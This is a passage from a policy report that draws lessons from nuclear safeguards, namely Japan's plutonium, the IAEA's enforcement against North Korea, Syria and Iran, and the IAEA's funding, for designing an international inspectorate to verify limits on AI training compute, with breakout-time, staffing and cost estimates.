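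The official deadline for completing the reprocessing plant is March 2027. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, finished explaining its detailed design to the regulator in June 2026, but said in *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年6月8日時点）* (2026) that it needed another three to four months to prepare an amended application. In July an official from the government's energy agency told Aomori's governor that a delay was possible, according to *News Watch* (2026), published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. In September the plant still had no clear path to completion.

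At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate about 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, or roughly 825 SQ. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator now plans to separate 0.6 tonnes between October 2027 and March 2028, rising to 3.2 tonnes a year by the financial year 2030. A neighbouring plant would turn 2.0 tonnes into fuel that year, so even if everything went to plan, Japan would separate plutonium faster than it could turn it into fuel.

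### Energy policy or weapons option

On one reading, this is a lawful energy policy that has gone badly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets no limit on plutonium stocks. Japan has a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) and an Additional Protocol (AP), it publishes more about its plutonium than international guidelines require, and the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for it for 2025. (Hajime Matsukubo of CNIC complains in *Reference Material* that the published figures have become less detailed since the release for 2022.)

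Fuel storage is also a mundane reason to continue the project. Aomori accepted spent fuel on the understanding that the operator would reprocess it, and a 1998 agreement requires the fuel to leave the prefecture if the project fails. The power companies would then have to find room for it at their reactors, some of which have little storage space left.

The other reading is that Japan keeps the programme partly to preserve the option of building weapons. A 1969 Foreign Ministry policy paper, since made public, advised that Japan should not have nuclear weapons for the time being but should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, who later became prime minister, described the ability to make a warhead fairly quickly as a tacit deterrent and a reason to keep civilian reactors.

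Recent politics has given this reading more weight. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said Japan could not avoid discussing nuclear weapons, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*. The government was considering whether to revise its 1967 pledge not to make, possess or host them. In December 2025 a security adviser to the prime minister had said, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. In an April poll, however, 75 per cent wanted to keep the pledge and 21 per cent wanted to revise it.

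The energy explanation probably accounts for most of the stock. A government that mainly wanted a bomb would be unlikely to have left 34 tonnes of plutonium in Europe or spent three decades on a plant that doesn't work. But officials can value the option of building a bomb even if they did not set out to create it. Inspectors cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what a future government might do with plutonium that is fully accounted for.

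Safeguards verify how a state uses its material but do not limit its capability. In the 2025 accounts for the reprocessing plants, where nothing was being processed, the recorded and measured stocks differed by about 3 kg, less than half an SQ. That is good evidence that nobody took any plutonium, but it has no bearing on whether 470 SQ should be there at all.

### How the neighbours respond

China regularly complains about the stock, most recently in August 2026, according to WION's *China Sounds Nuclear Alarm Over Japan’s 44-Tonne Plutonium Stockpile* (2026). It also objects to Japan's wider rearmament. Rahman (2026), in *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments*, reports that Japan's ruling party plans to revise three security documents by the end of the year and may seek nuclear-powered submarines. China's complaint would be more persuasive if China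 were open about its own plutonium. It is the only country of the nine in the Cabinet Office's comparison of civil stocks whose figures are marked as unreported.

South Korea has responded by asking for the same treatment. In a 1988 agreement, the United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel. South Korea never received the same general permission, which its politicians have long called unfair. In November 2025, the United States agreed to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. If that happens, a second country in the region will have much of what Japan has, again without breaking any rule.

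Political scientists have tried to measure whether latency deters rivals or provokes them. In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach listed the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries built from 1939 to 2012, and found that countries with such plants were less likely to become targets in military disputes. *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), by Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, found few security benefits and some costs. Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence without Arms* (2024), argues that latency strengthens deterrence but can also set off conflict and arms races.

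These results rest on only about 30 countries, and countries do not acquire enrichment plants at random. A country that feels threatened has more reason to build a plant and is also more likely to end up in a dispute, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) found that between 1941 and 2000 governments were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so, if they had recently fought that country. This suggests that a government may tolerate a capability in an ally that would alarm it in an enemy.

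### Limits on capability

Governments have tried three ways of limiting what a state is able to do, as distinct from checking what it does.

| Limit | Nuclear example | Why states resist |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on stocks or equipment | The 2015 deal with Iran capped its enriched uranium and centrifuges | It restricts activities that other states carry on freely |
| Ban on enrichment or reprocessing | The United Arab Emirates renounced both in its 2009 agreement with the United States | It gives up a right under the NPT, perhaps for good |
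| Shared fuel supply | An IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds low-enriched uranium for states whose supplies fail | Buyers depend on foreign hosts and suppliers |

A cap can lengthen breakout time by a predictable amount. The American negotiators of the Iran deal aimed for about a year, up from two or three months. A ban is simpler to inspect, because any plant is a violation, but few countries have volunteered for one. North and South Korea agreed in 1992 to have neither enrichment nor reprocessing plants, and North Korea broke the agreement. The Emirates accepted a ban, but secured a clause letting them reopen the terms if the United States gave a neighbour a better deal.

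The IAEA has had a stronger power on paper since 1957. Its Statute lets it require states to deposit surplus plutonium from safeguarded projects with the agency. From 1978 to 1982, experts from member states tried to design an international plutonium store on this basis, but they could not agree, partly because they disagreed about who would decide when an owner could have its plutonium back. In 2005 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed a five-year pause in building new enrichment and reprocessing plants, but governments did not adopt it. States that already had such plants did not want to stop, and the others saw the pause as another rule dividing countries into two classes.

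### AI breakout time

Suppose an AI agreement forbids any unapproved training run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the size used in earlier examples. For chips like those in the earlier compute balance (10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation),

breakout time = 10²⁷ / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds

This comes to about 290 days on 100,000 chips and 29 days on a million. A million chips is about a twentieth of the world total that Epoch AI counted, and a large licensed developer could lawfully own that many to serve its customers. To start a forbidden run, it would move customers' work off the chips and load different software.

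Suppose, optimistically, that inspectors notice unexplained computing after 7 days, spend 14 days ruling out a faulty meter or an innocent explanation, and that governments take 30 more to agree on a response and carry it out. The response would then be complete 51 days after the computing began. A developer with 100,000 chips would have done less than a fifth of the run by then, but one with a million would have finished three weeks earlier. Instruments that detected the computing instantly would save only 7 of the 51 days.

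The same calculation can be used to set a cap on chips for a chosen breakout time. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 29 million chip-days, so to keep breakout time above 51 days, no developer could have more than about 570,000 such chips available for training. If governments needed six months, the limit would be about 160,000. The cap, like the threshold for declaring sites, would have to be set in operations per second, and the parties would have to refuse to raise it as chips improved.

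### What a licensed developer already has

These times assume that the developer starts from nothing, but a licensed developer already has the weights of its latest lawful model and can continue training from them. The next table shows how long the rest of the run would take if training that model had already used half or nine-tenths of the forbidden amount.

| Chips | From scratch | Half already done | Nine-tenths already done |
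|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | 145 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 58 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 14 days | 3 days |

Enrichment poses the same problem, since a plant that has made ordinary reactor fuel has done about two-thirds of the work needed to make weapons material. The comparison is not exact, because a developer planning a run of 10²⁷ operations from the start would probably choose a larger model, so continuing to train a smaller one might give a somewhat worse result. But a developer can save computing by using the old model to produce training data for the new one.

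Staff and methods matter at least as much. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, and only a minority for the final training runs of models it released. A licensed developer could legally run such experiments below the threshold until it knew which design, data and settings to use. Its engineers would also have learned to keep a very large cluster running. Little would remain except the final training run, and a more efficient method it had kept secret would shorten that too.

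A government that seized Japan's plutonium would still have to build a weapon, which would be unusual work for a civilian nuclear industry. In AI, a forbidden training run is the developer's ordinary work on a larger scale. Rivals would therefore have less warning, and they might reasonably worry about any large computing cluster, whatever its owner said. We can only guess whether this would deter or provoke them, because the nuclear studies concern a slower technology.

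An AI agreement would therefore need limits on capability as well as inspection. The easiest is to keep a wide gap between the largest lawful run and the forbidden one. If licences stopped at 10²⁶ operations, a developer would still have to do nine-tenths of the forbidden run, which would take 26 days on a million chips. Another limit is to put most chips behind the slow network links described earlier. A developer with 900,000 of its million chips restricted would have the breakout time of a 100,000-chip cluster, less any time it saved by rewiring the restricted chips or using a method like DiLoCo. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the rewiring.

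The strictest limit would confine the largest training runs to one jointly owned laboratory, as Bilge's draft treaty proposes. Governments would probably resist this for the reasons they resisted shared nuclear plants, and AI companies would also object that they need to move chips between training and serving customers from day to day. Requiring slow links would reduce that flexibility but let companies keep their chips, so it is the most likely of these limits to be accepted.

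## Responding when access is refused

A long breakout time is useful only if governments respond before it runs out. The IAEA has a formal procedure for dealing with states that keep inspectors out, and has used it against North Korea, Syria and Iran.

### From an anomaly to the Security Council

The procedure comes from INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's Statute.

1. Inspectors find an anomaly, such as a broken seal, missing material or an unexpected particle in a swipe sample.
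2. The IAEA asks the state to explain it, and may request a visit under the Additional Protocol (AP) if the state has one.
3. If the answers are inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the places that routine inspections cover. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can declare access "essential and urgent" and require it without delay.
4. The Board can find that the IAEA is unable to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material.
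5. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and call on it to put matters right.
6. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The fourth step concerns what inspectors can establish, and the fifth concerns whether the state has broken its agreement. The procedure sets almost no deadlines. The Board has 35 member states and normally decides by majority vote, with no vetoes. It can cut off the IAEA's help to a state and recommend that the General Conference, where all members vote, suspend the state's membership privileges. But only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

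### North Korea and Syria

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like stores for the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites, the only time it has demanded one against a state's wishes.

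North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme and postponed the question of past production. When the deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The Board reported it to the Security Council again the next month, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

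In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria before any inspectors had visited it. Syria said it had been an ordinary military building, cleared away the wreckage and built over the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria would not let them return. The IAEA never asked for a special inspection. In 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Inspectors did not reach related sites until 2024. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has since agreed to wider access.

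### Iran from 2021 to the first attacks

Iran applied the Additional Protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal but never ratified it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Inspectors could still visit declared plants, but they received no updated declarations under the protocol and could not make short-notice visits elsewhere. They also lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges.

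Iran meanwhile began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which no other state without nuclear weapons had done under the NPT. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to that level, out of 9,875 kg of enriched uranium. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this 60 per cent material. The full 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

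On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran non-compliant for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. These findings came from the long investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites, and inspectors were still checking Iran's declared stock at the time.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The campaign, which ended on 24 June, affected seven declared facilities that held nuclear material. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety.

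### The suspension law, the Cairo agreement and the second war

On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he had not condemned Israel by name.

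On 9 September in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones, and Iran agreed to report on the bombed sites and their material. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's statement to the IAEA Board that November. But Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an IAEA report that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement itself. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock, and Iran terminated the agreement the same day.

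In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA asked to visit, and Iran answered that the tunnels had been illegally attacked. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi gave technical advice at indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspectors stopped work. In March, the IAEA used satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

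Inspectors returned to Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel, in June and September. They have not been back to any of the bombed sites.

### The referral and the position in November 2026

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Asked for regular reports on the uranium stock | 19 | 3 | 12 |
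| 10 June 2026 | Regretted a year without remedy and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all four resolutions. After the last vote, they and Iran said the resolution lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

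Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed extending the mandate of a panel of experts on UN sanctions against Iran, although 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted for it. Russia argued that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired in October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). When Grossi spoke at a Council meeting on 27 October and asked Iran for immediate access, observers already saw the referral as largely symbolic (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

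According to the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November, inspectors still did not know the exact location of the newer Isfahan plant or whether it held nuclear material. They could not say where the 440.9 kg was, how much of it remained or whether Iran was still enriching uranium. The IAEA aims to verify such material every month, and by then it had gone 17 months without doing so. It told the Board that it was ready to resume work at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". At the Board's meeting on 19 November, Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of stonewalling.

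### Iran's reasons and the IAEA's reply

Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions allow. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November Iran added that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Iran also fears that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes its statement to the November meeting, which noted that the United States sits on the Board and would learn what inspectors found. The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

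The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The IAEA Board's June 2026 resolution also says that Iran cannot amend or suspend the agreement unilaterally. The four Western governments add that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason for inspectors to stay away.

Fear of further attacks does not explain everything Iran has withheld, though the fear is reasonable, since the second war began during negotiations. The IAEA offered to review the design of the Isfahan plant at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so that nobody would have to visit a bombed site, but Iran still did not provide the design. Iran had also ended its Additional Protocol measures and restricted inspectors' access more than four years before the bombing began.

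### What inspection achieved

Inspectors gave governments a precise, largely verified figure for how much of its most dangerous material Iran held on the day the attacks began. If inspectors ever regain access, they will know how much uranium to look for. Few governments could have produced such a figure, and fewer would have believed one from Israel or the United States. A majority of the IAEA's Board, with members from several continents, accepted the agency's account of what Iran had failed to do.

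The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not force Iran to give inspectors access. Its Board's finding that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations did not prevent a war that began a day later, and it gave no legal authority for an attack. The attacks then cut inspectors off from material they had been checking regularly, so governments knew less about Iran's uranium than before.

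Referral has worked better in the past. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favor. Those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal. The great powers no longer agreed in 2026, although the procedure was the same.

### Lessons for AI

Wasil drew three lessons for AI from Iran and from chemical weapons in Syria and Russia. Inspectors provide valuable information, compliance will rise and fall over time, and enforcement depends on major powers, which can block it or abandon an agreement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, for example, but Russia supported Syria and blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

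Wasil still thinks an AI agreement could be worthwhile, because it would need to last only until researchers learned to control very advanced systems, perhaps 10 to 50 years. The 2015 Iran deal gives this some support, since it limited enrichment for several years. But Wasil wrote in 2024, and AI has since advanced so quickly that even a few months of non-compliance could matter.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published a second assessment, *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, during the bombing of June 2025. Brundage thinks an AI inspectorate needs access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. The IAEA largely had both, Brundage argues, but this did not prevent war. Brundage favours creating an AI inspectorate and expects chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains, but doubts that inspectors could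 settle what to do about a country that rejects the rules.

Brundage is right about the limits of credibility but overstates the IAEA's access, which had been shrinking since 2021. Iran is therefore a poor test of whether full inspection can prevent a war. Brundage makes a stronger point about what he calls the "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether they had. AI inspectors might similarly know about every chip at a site but miss a developer's decision to switch off an important safety feature. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help, but nobody knows which risks they would work for.

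### Reporting facts or judging compliance

IAEA staff report what they have found and what they could not verify, and the Board decides whether a state has broken its agreement, so inspectors do not have to act as judges. Iran and its allies still called the process political, and it was slow. After finding Iran in non-compliance, the Board waited 454 days before reporting it to the Security Council. The four Western governments say the Statute required the Board to report Iran, and that the Board had delayed to give Iran more chances (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). In that time, the 100,000-chip data centre in earlier examples could finish 15 training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

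An AI inspectorate should probably go slightly further than reporting facts. Its staff could also decide, without a vote, whether they were able to verify a developer's declaration. If inspectors had been locked out for seven days, the inspectorate would have to publish that it could not verify the declaration, along with the largest training run the site could have completed in that time. Staff would not have to judge motives, and a developer whose building had caught fire would get the same notice as one that was cheating. The member governments would then decide whether there had been a violation. Leaving that decision to staff would be faster, but a government that lost such a ruling would have a strong reason to attack the inspectorate.

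### A veto by a major AI power

If violations of an AI agreement were referred to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. The General Assembly cannot overturn a veto, but it now meets to discuss each one, as it did on 1 October over the Iran panel (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

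The 2015 Iran deal partly solved this problem by reversing the vote. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore bring sanctions back but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the old resolutions returned the next month. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and could veto any extension of the experts' mandate because that required an ordinary vote.

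An AI agreement could use the same device without involving the Security Council. Suppliers would stop shipping chips to a country a fixed number of days after the inspectorate reported that it could not verify compliance, unless a large majority of members voted to continue. The agreement would also need to fund monitoring of this embargo in advance, so that nobody could veto it later.

This would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but little on China or the United States. Against either of them, the most credible response would be to let the other parties exceed their own limits until inspectors regained access. That might restore a balance, but it could also restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent, or give a government that already wanted to leave a welcome excuse to do so.

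### Inspection records as target lists

There is no public evidence that IAEA records guided the attacks on Iran. Israel and the United States had watched the main enrichment plants for years. But Iran had declared those plants and admitted inspectors, and this did not protect the plants. Other governments may conclude that keeping a site secret is safer, although an undeclared site would also give a rival more reason to fear the worst.

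Declaring the addresses of large data centres would add little to the danger, because satellites can find most of them. A detailed declaration is more sensitive because it would show where the power enters, which cooling plant serves which hall and which building is training the most advanced model. An attacker could use these details to do the most damage with the fewest bombs or through a cyberattack. The inspectorate could leave detailed plans at the site and give member governments only its conclusions and totals. Iran's complaint suggests that limiting access in this way matters most when a likely attacker sits on the governing board.

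The parties could also promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites covered every January since 1992, even in years when they came close to war. A similar promise between the United States and China might also cover cyberattacks, though these are harder to trace.

If someone bombed a data centre, inspectors would face a problem like the one at Isfahan. An operator with 100,000 chips could remove 16,000 from the ruins and report them destroyed. Those 16,000 would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 180 days. A chip that no longer responds to a signature request might be burned or just unplugged, so inspectors would have to search the wreckage for serial numbers. The operator would have to let them in while it still feared another attack.

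## Building the inspectorate

An inspectorate needs staff, instruments and reliable funding. The IAEA runs its inspections on less money than a large AI developer spends on one data centre, and it often receives that money late.

### What IAEA safeguards cost

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the IAEA's €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to verification. The three divisions that inspect plants receive only two-fifths of the verification money.

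| Work | Budget for 2026, € million |
|---|---|
| Three inspection divisions | 68.6 |
| Instruments | 25.0 |
| Computers and software | 18.2 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 |
| Other | 5.1 |

The verification budget was the same in 2025, when inspectors made nearly 3,000 visits, so each visit cost about €57,000 on average, including all supporting work. The budget excludes voluntary contributions.

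In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, nuclear policy researchers at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, put the number of inspectors at about 800. That probably counts the whole safeguards department, since the usual estimate for those who visit plants is about 300. New inspectors take an introductory course lasting several months, then learn about particular plants and instruments on the job.

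The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, for analyzing nuclear material and environmental samples. In 2025 it reported that it also uses 26 qualified laboratories belonging to 13 countries and the European Commission. Several laboratories can therefore check one another's results, and no single country controls the evidence. An AI inspectorate would need a similar network of laboratories to examine chips and repeat training runs.

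### More work, the same money

The amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards are at record levels and still rising. But member states have frozen the IAEA's budget in euros for 2026 and 2027, rejecting a proposal to let it rise with prices. The IAEA estimates that this cuts the budget in real terms by 3.8 per cent a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. It has found savings of €4.4 million, less than a tenth of that amount.

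Better equipment helps a little. Software that picks out important surveillance images now saves inspectors time at seven Canadian facilities. But the agency must also prepare for new kinds of facilities, including underground stores for spent fuel in Finland and Sweden.

Politics limits how much of the IAEA's budget can go to inspection. The G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, wants spending to reflect the equal importance of the agency's three main tasks, one of which is promoting peaceful nuclear technology. Verification already takes 39 per cent of the operating budget. Belfield would likewise give an AI agency a duty to spread the benefits of AI as well as to inspect. That might attract countries with no frontier developers, but they would then have a reason to resist spending more on inspectors.

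### When the largest members pay late

The United States and China together are supposed to pay about 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, and both have increasingly paid late. In May 2026 the EU said €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of what members had been asked to pay for 2025. In June the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

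An IAEA member loses its vote once it is more than two years behind on its payments. Carlson and Tilemann say this has prevented long defaults, but a government can still pay many months late without penalty. The EU (2026) supports raising the agency's reserve to a twelfth of the regular budget. That would be about €37 million, less than a third of the money outstanding in May.

The chemical weapons inspectorate has the same funding problem. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that it is missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Stricker (2026) points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the US State Department has described two leading non-proliferation agencies as directly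 advancing national security, but they still face limits on American funding.

Relying on annual payments from governments would be more dangerous for an AI inspectorate than for a nuclear one, because the countries likely to pay most also have the most to inspect. Such a country could slow inspections by paying late, without turning any inspectors away. An AI agreement should therefore give the inspectorate an income that does not depend on these payments.

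### Forty years to build a system

The IAEA began work in 1957 in Vienna's Grand Hotel. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) repeats a legend that staff reached the safeguards department through the laundry room. The first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model for comprehensive agreements followed in 1971, and the Additional Protocol in 1997. In June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no Additional Protocol in force.

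Several important parts of the system of nuclear controls were added only after a failure. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led to environmental sampling, earlier declarations of new plants, and the Additional Protocol. Even after that discovery, governments took six years to agree on the protocol's text.

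Governments may not have that much time with AI, since developers can build a large data centre in months. Baker and colleagues note that shocks such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 have led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. But governments can respond to a crisis only with the tools they already have. If engineers have tested the instruments and inspectors have practised with them beforehand, governments could respond by setting up a working inspectorate rather than only agreeing to design one.

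### How many sites an AI inspectorate would cover

Nobody has published a full list of large AI data centres, so any count rests on assumptions. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each is treated as one H100, at most about 2,000 sites could have 10,000 chips or more, and at most about 200 could have 100,000 or more. The real numbers must be much lower, because some sites are far above the minimum and many chips are in sites too small to count.

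If 80 per cent of the chips are in sites above the lower threshold, averaging 40,000 chips each, there would be about 400 such sites. If 40 per cent of all chips are in sites above the higher threshold, averaging 200,000 each, there would be about 40 of those. The estimate of 400 is within the range of 335 to 1,325 given earlier for known data centres above 10 megawatts, although that range includes sites without AI chips. If operators have three or four sites each, the inspectorate would deal with about 100 companies and state bodies at the lower threshold and 10 to 15 at the higher one.

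### Staff and cost

The estimate below uses these assumptions:

- Each site with 100,000 chips or more receives a visit every month from four inspectors for five days.
- Each smaller site receives four visits a year from two inspectors for three days.
- An inspector spends 100 days a year at sites, and each inspector needs two other staff, such as analysts, engineers and security experts.
- Each member of staff costs €250,000 a year, including travel and offices. (The IAEA's verification budget comes to about €214,000 a head if it has 800 safeguards staff, but that includes equipment.)
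- Developers carry out 20 large training runs a year. The inspectorate checks them on five isolated machines of 1,000 H100s, each of which can check about four runs a year by the method described earlier. Each machine costs €40 million and lasts four years, and power and upkeep for all five cost €7 million a year.
- Instruments cost €500,000 for a large site and €100,000 for a smaller one, and also last four years.

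| | Sites with at least 100,000 chips | Sites with at least 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 40 | 400 |
| Visits a year | 480 | 1,920 |
| Inspectors | 96 | 182 |
| All staff | 288 | 547 |
| Staff cost a year | €72 million | €137 million |
| Machines for repeating training | €57 million | €57 million |
| Instruments at sites | €5 million | €14 million |
| Total a year | €134 million | €208 million |

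Both totals are close to what the IAEA spends on verification, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If inspectors spent only 50 days a year at sites, for instance, the staff cost would double. The totals also leave out research on new instruments and the costs to governments and companies.

The lower threshold looks like good value. It raises the annual cost by about €74 million, or a little over half, and brings another two-fifths of the world's chips under inspection. It also makes it harder to carry out a forbidden run undetected.

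These sums are small for the industry. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, more than 13 times the larger annual budget. A charge of about €13 a year on each chip at the covered sites would pay for everything. Governments could require chip makers to collect four years' worth at sale, which would add about 0.2 per cent to the price. The money would then arrive without an annual vote in Washington or Beijing. A government could still order its chip makers to stop paying, so the inspectorate would need a reserve of at least several months' spending.

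### Hiring people the companies also want

In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One bonus of that size would pay all 288 people in the smaller inspectorate for more than a year. Industry also wants nuclear inspectors' skills, but no power company offers them money on this scale.

Most of the work does not require a leading AI researcher. Electricians, network engineers and data-centre technicians can count chips, trace cables and install meters, and accountants can compare job logs with bills. The inspectorate would need perhaps 50 people who understand frontier training well enough to notice a false explanation. Paying them €1 million each instead of €250,000 would add €37.5 million a year, or about 18 per cent of the larger budget. That is affordable, but governments might object to international officials who earn several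 times as much as a head of government.

Borrowing experts would be cheaper than hiring them. The IAEA uses specialists whom member states lend and pay for, much as ABACC does in Brazil and Argentina. Universities and the government institutes that already test AI models could lend staff in the same way. Borrowed staff keep their skills up to date but may feel loyal to the employer they will return to.

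The harder problem is what people do after they leave. An inspector who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. The ban on industry work suggested earlier for American and Chinese inspectors would help, but few would accept it unless the inspectorate paid them while the ban lasted. The inspectorate could also give each specialist only part of a developer's record. This would limit what a departing employee could take to a competitor, but it would make complicated fraud harder to spot.

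### Which body, and in what order

Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency has five phases. Government institutes first test new models, then build a network for sharing data and methods. International AI summits, perhaps with a permanent secretariat, turn the shared methods into standards. The agency then begins monitoring by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and tries out remote checks on chips. The last phase is trial inspections of data centres, in which inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring features.

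Other proposals differ on who should join and what should come first.

| Proposal | Likely members | Main powers | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | American allies, without China | Set standards, inspect the largest sites, and advise which countries may import chips | Testing models |
| Trager and colleagues | Any state that meets the standard | Certify governments' rules, with trade limits on the rest | Common standards |
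| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | A coalition led by the United States and China | Limit the size of training runs and monitor even small clusters | Limits and monitoring together |

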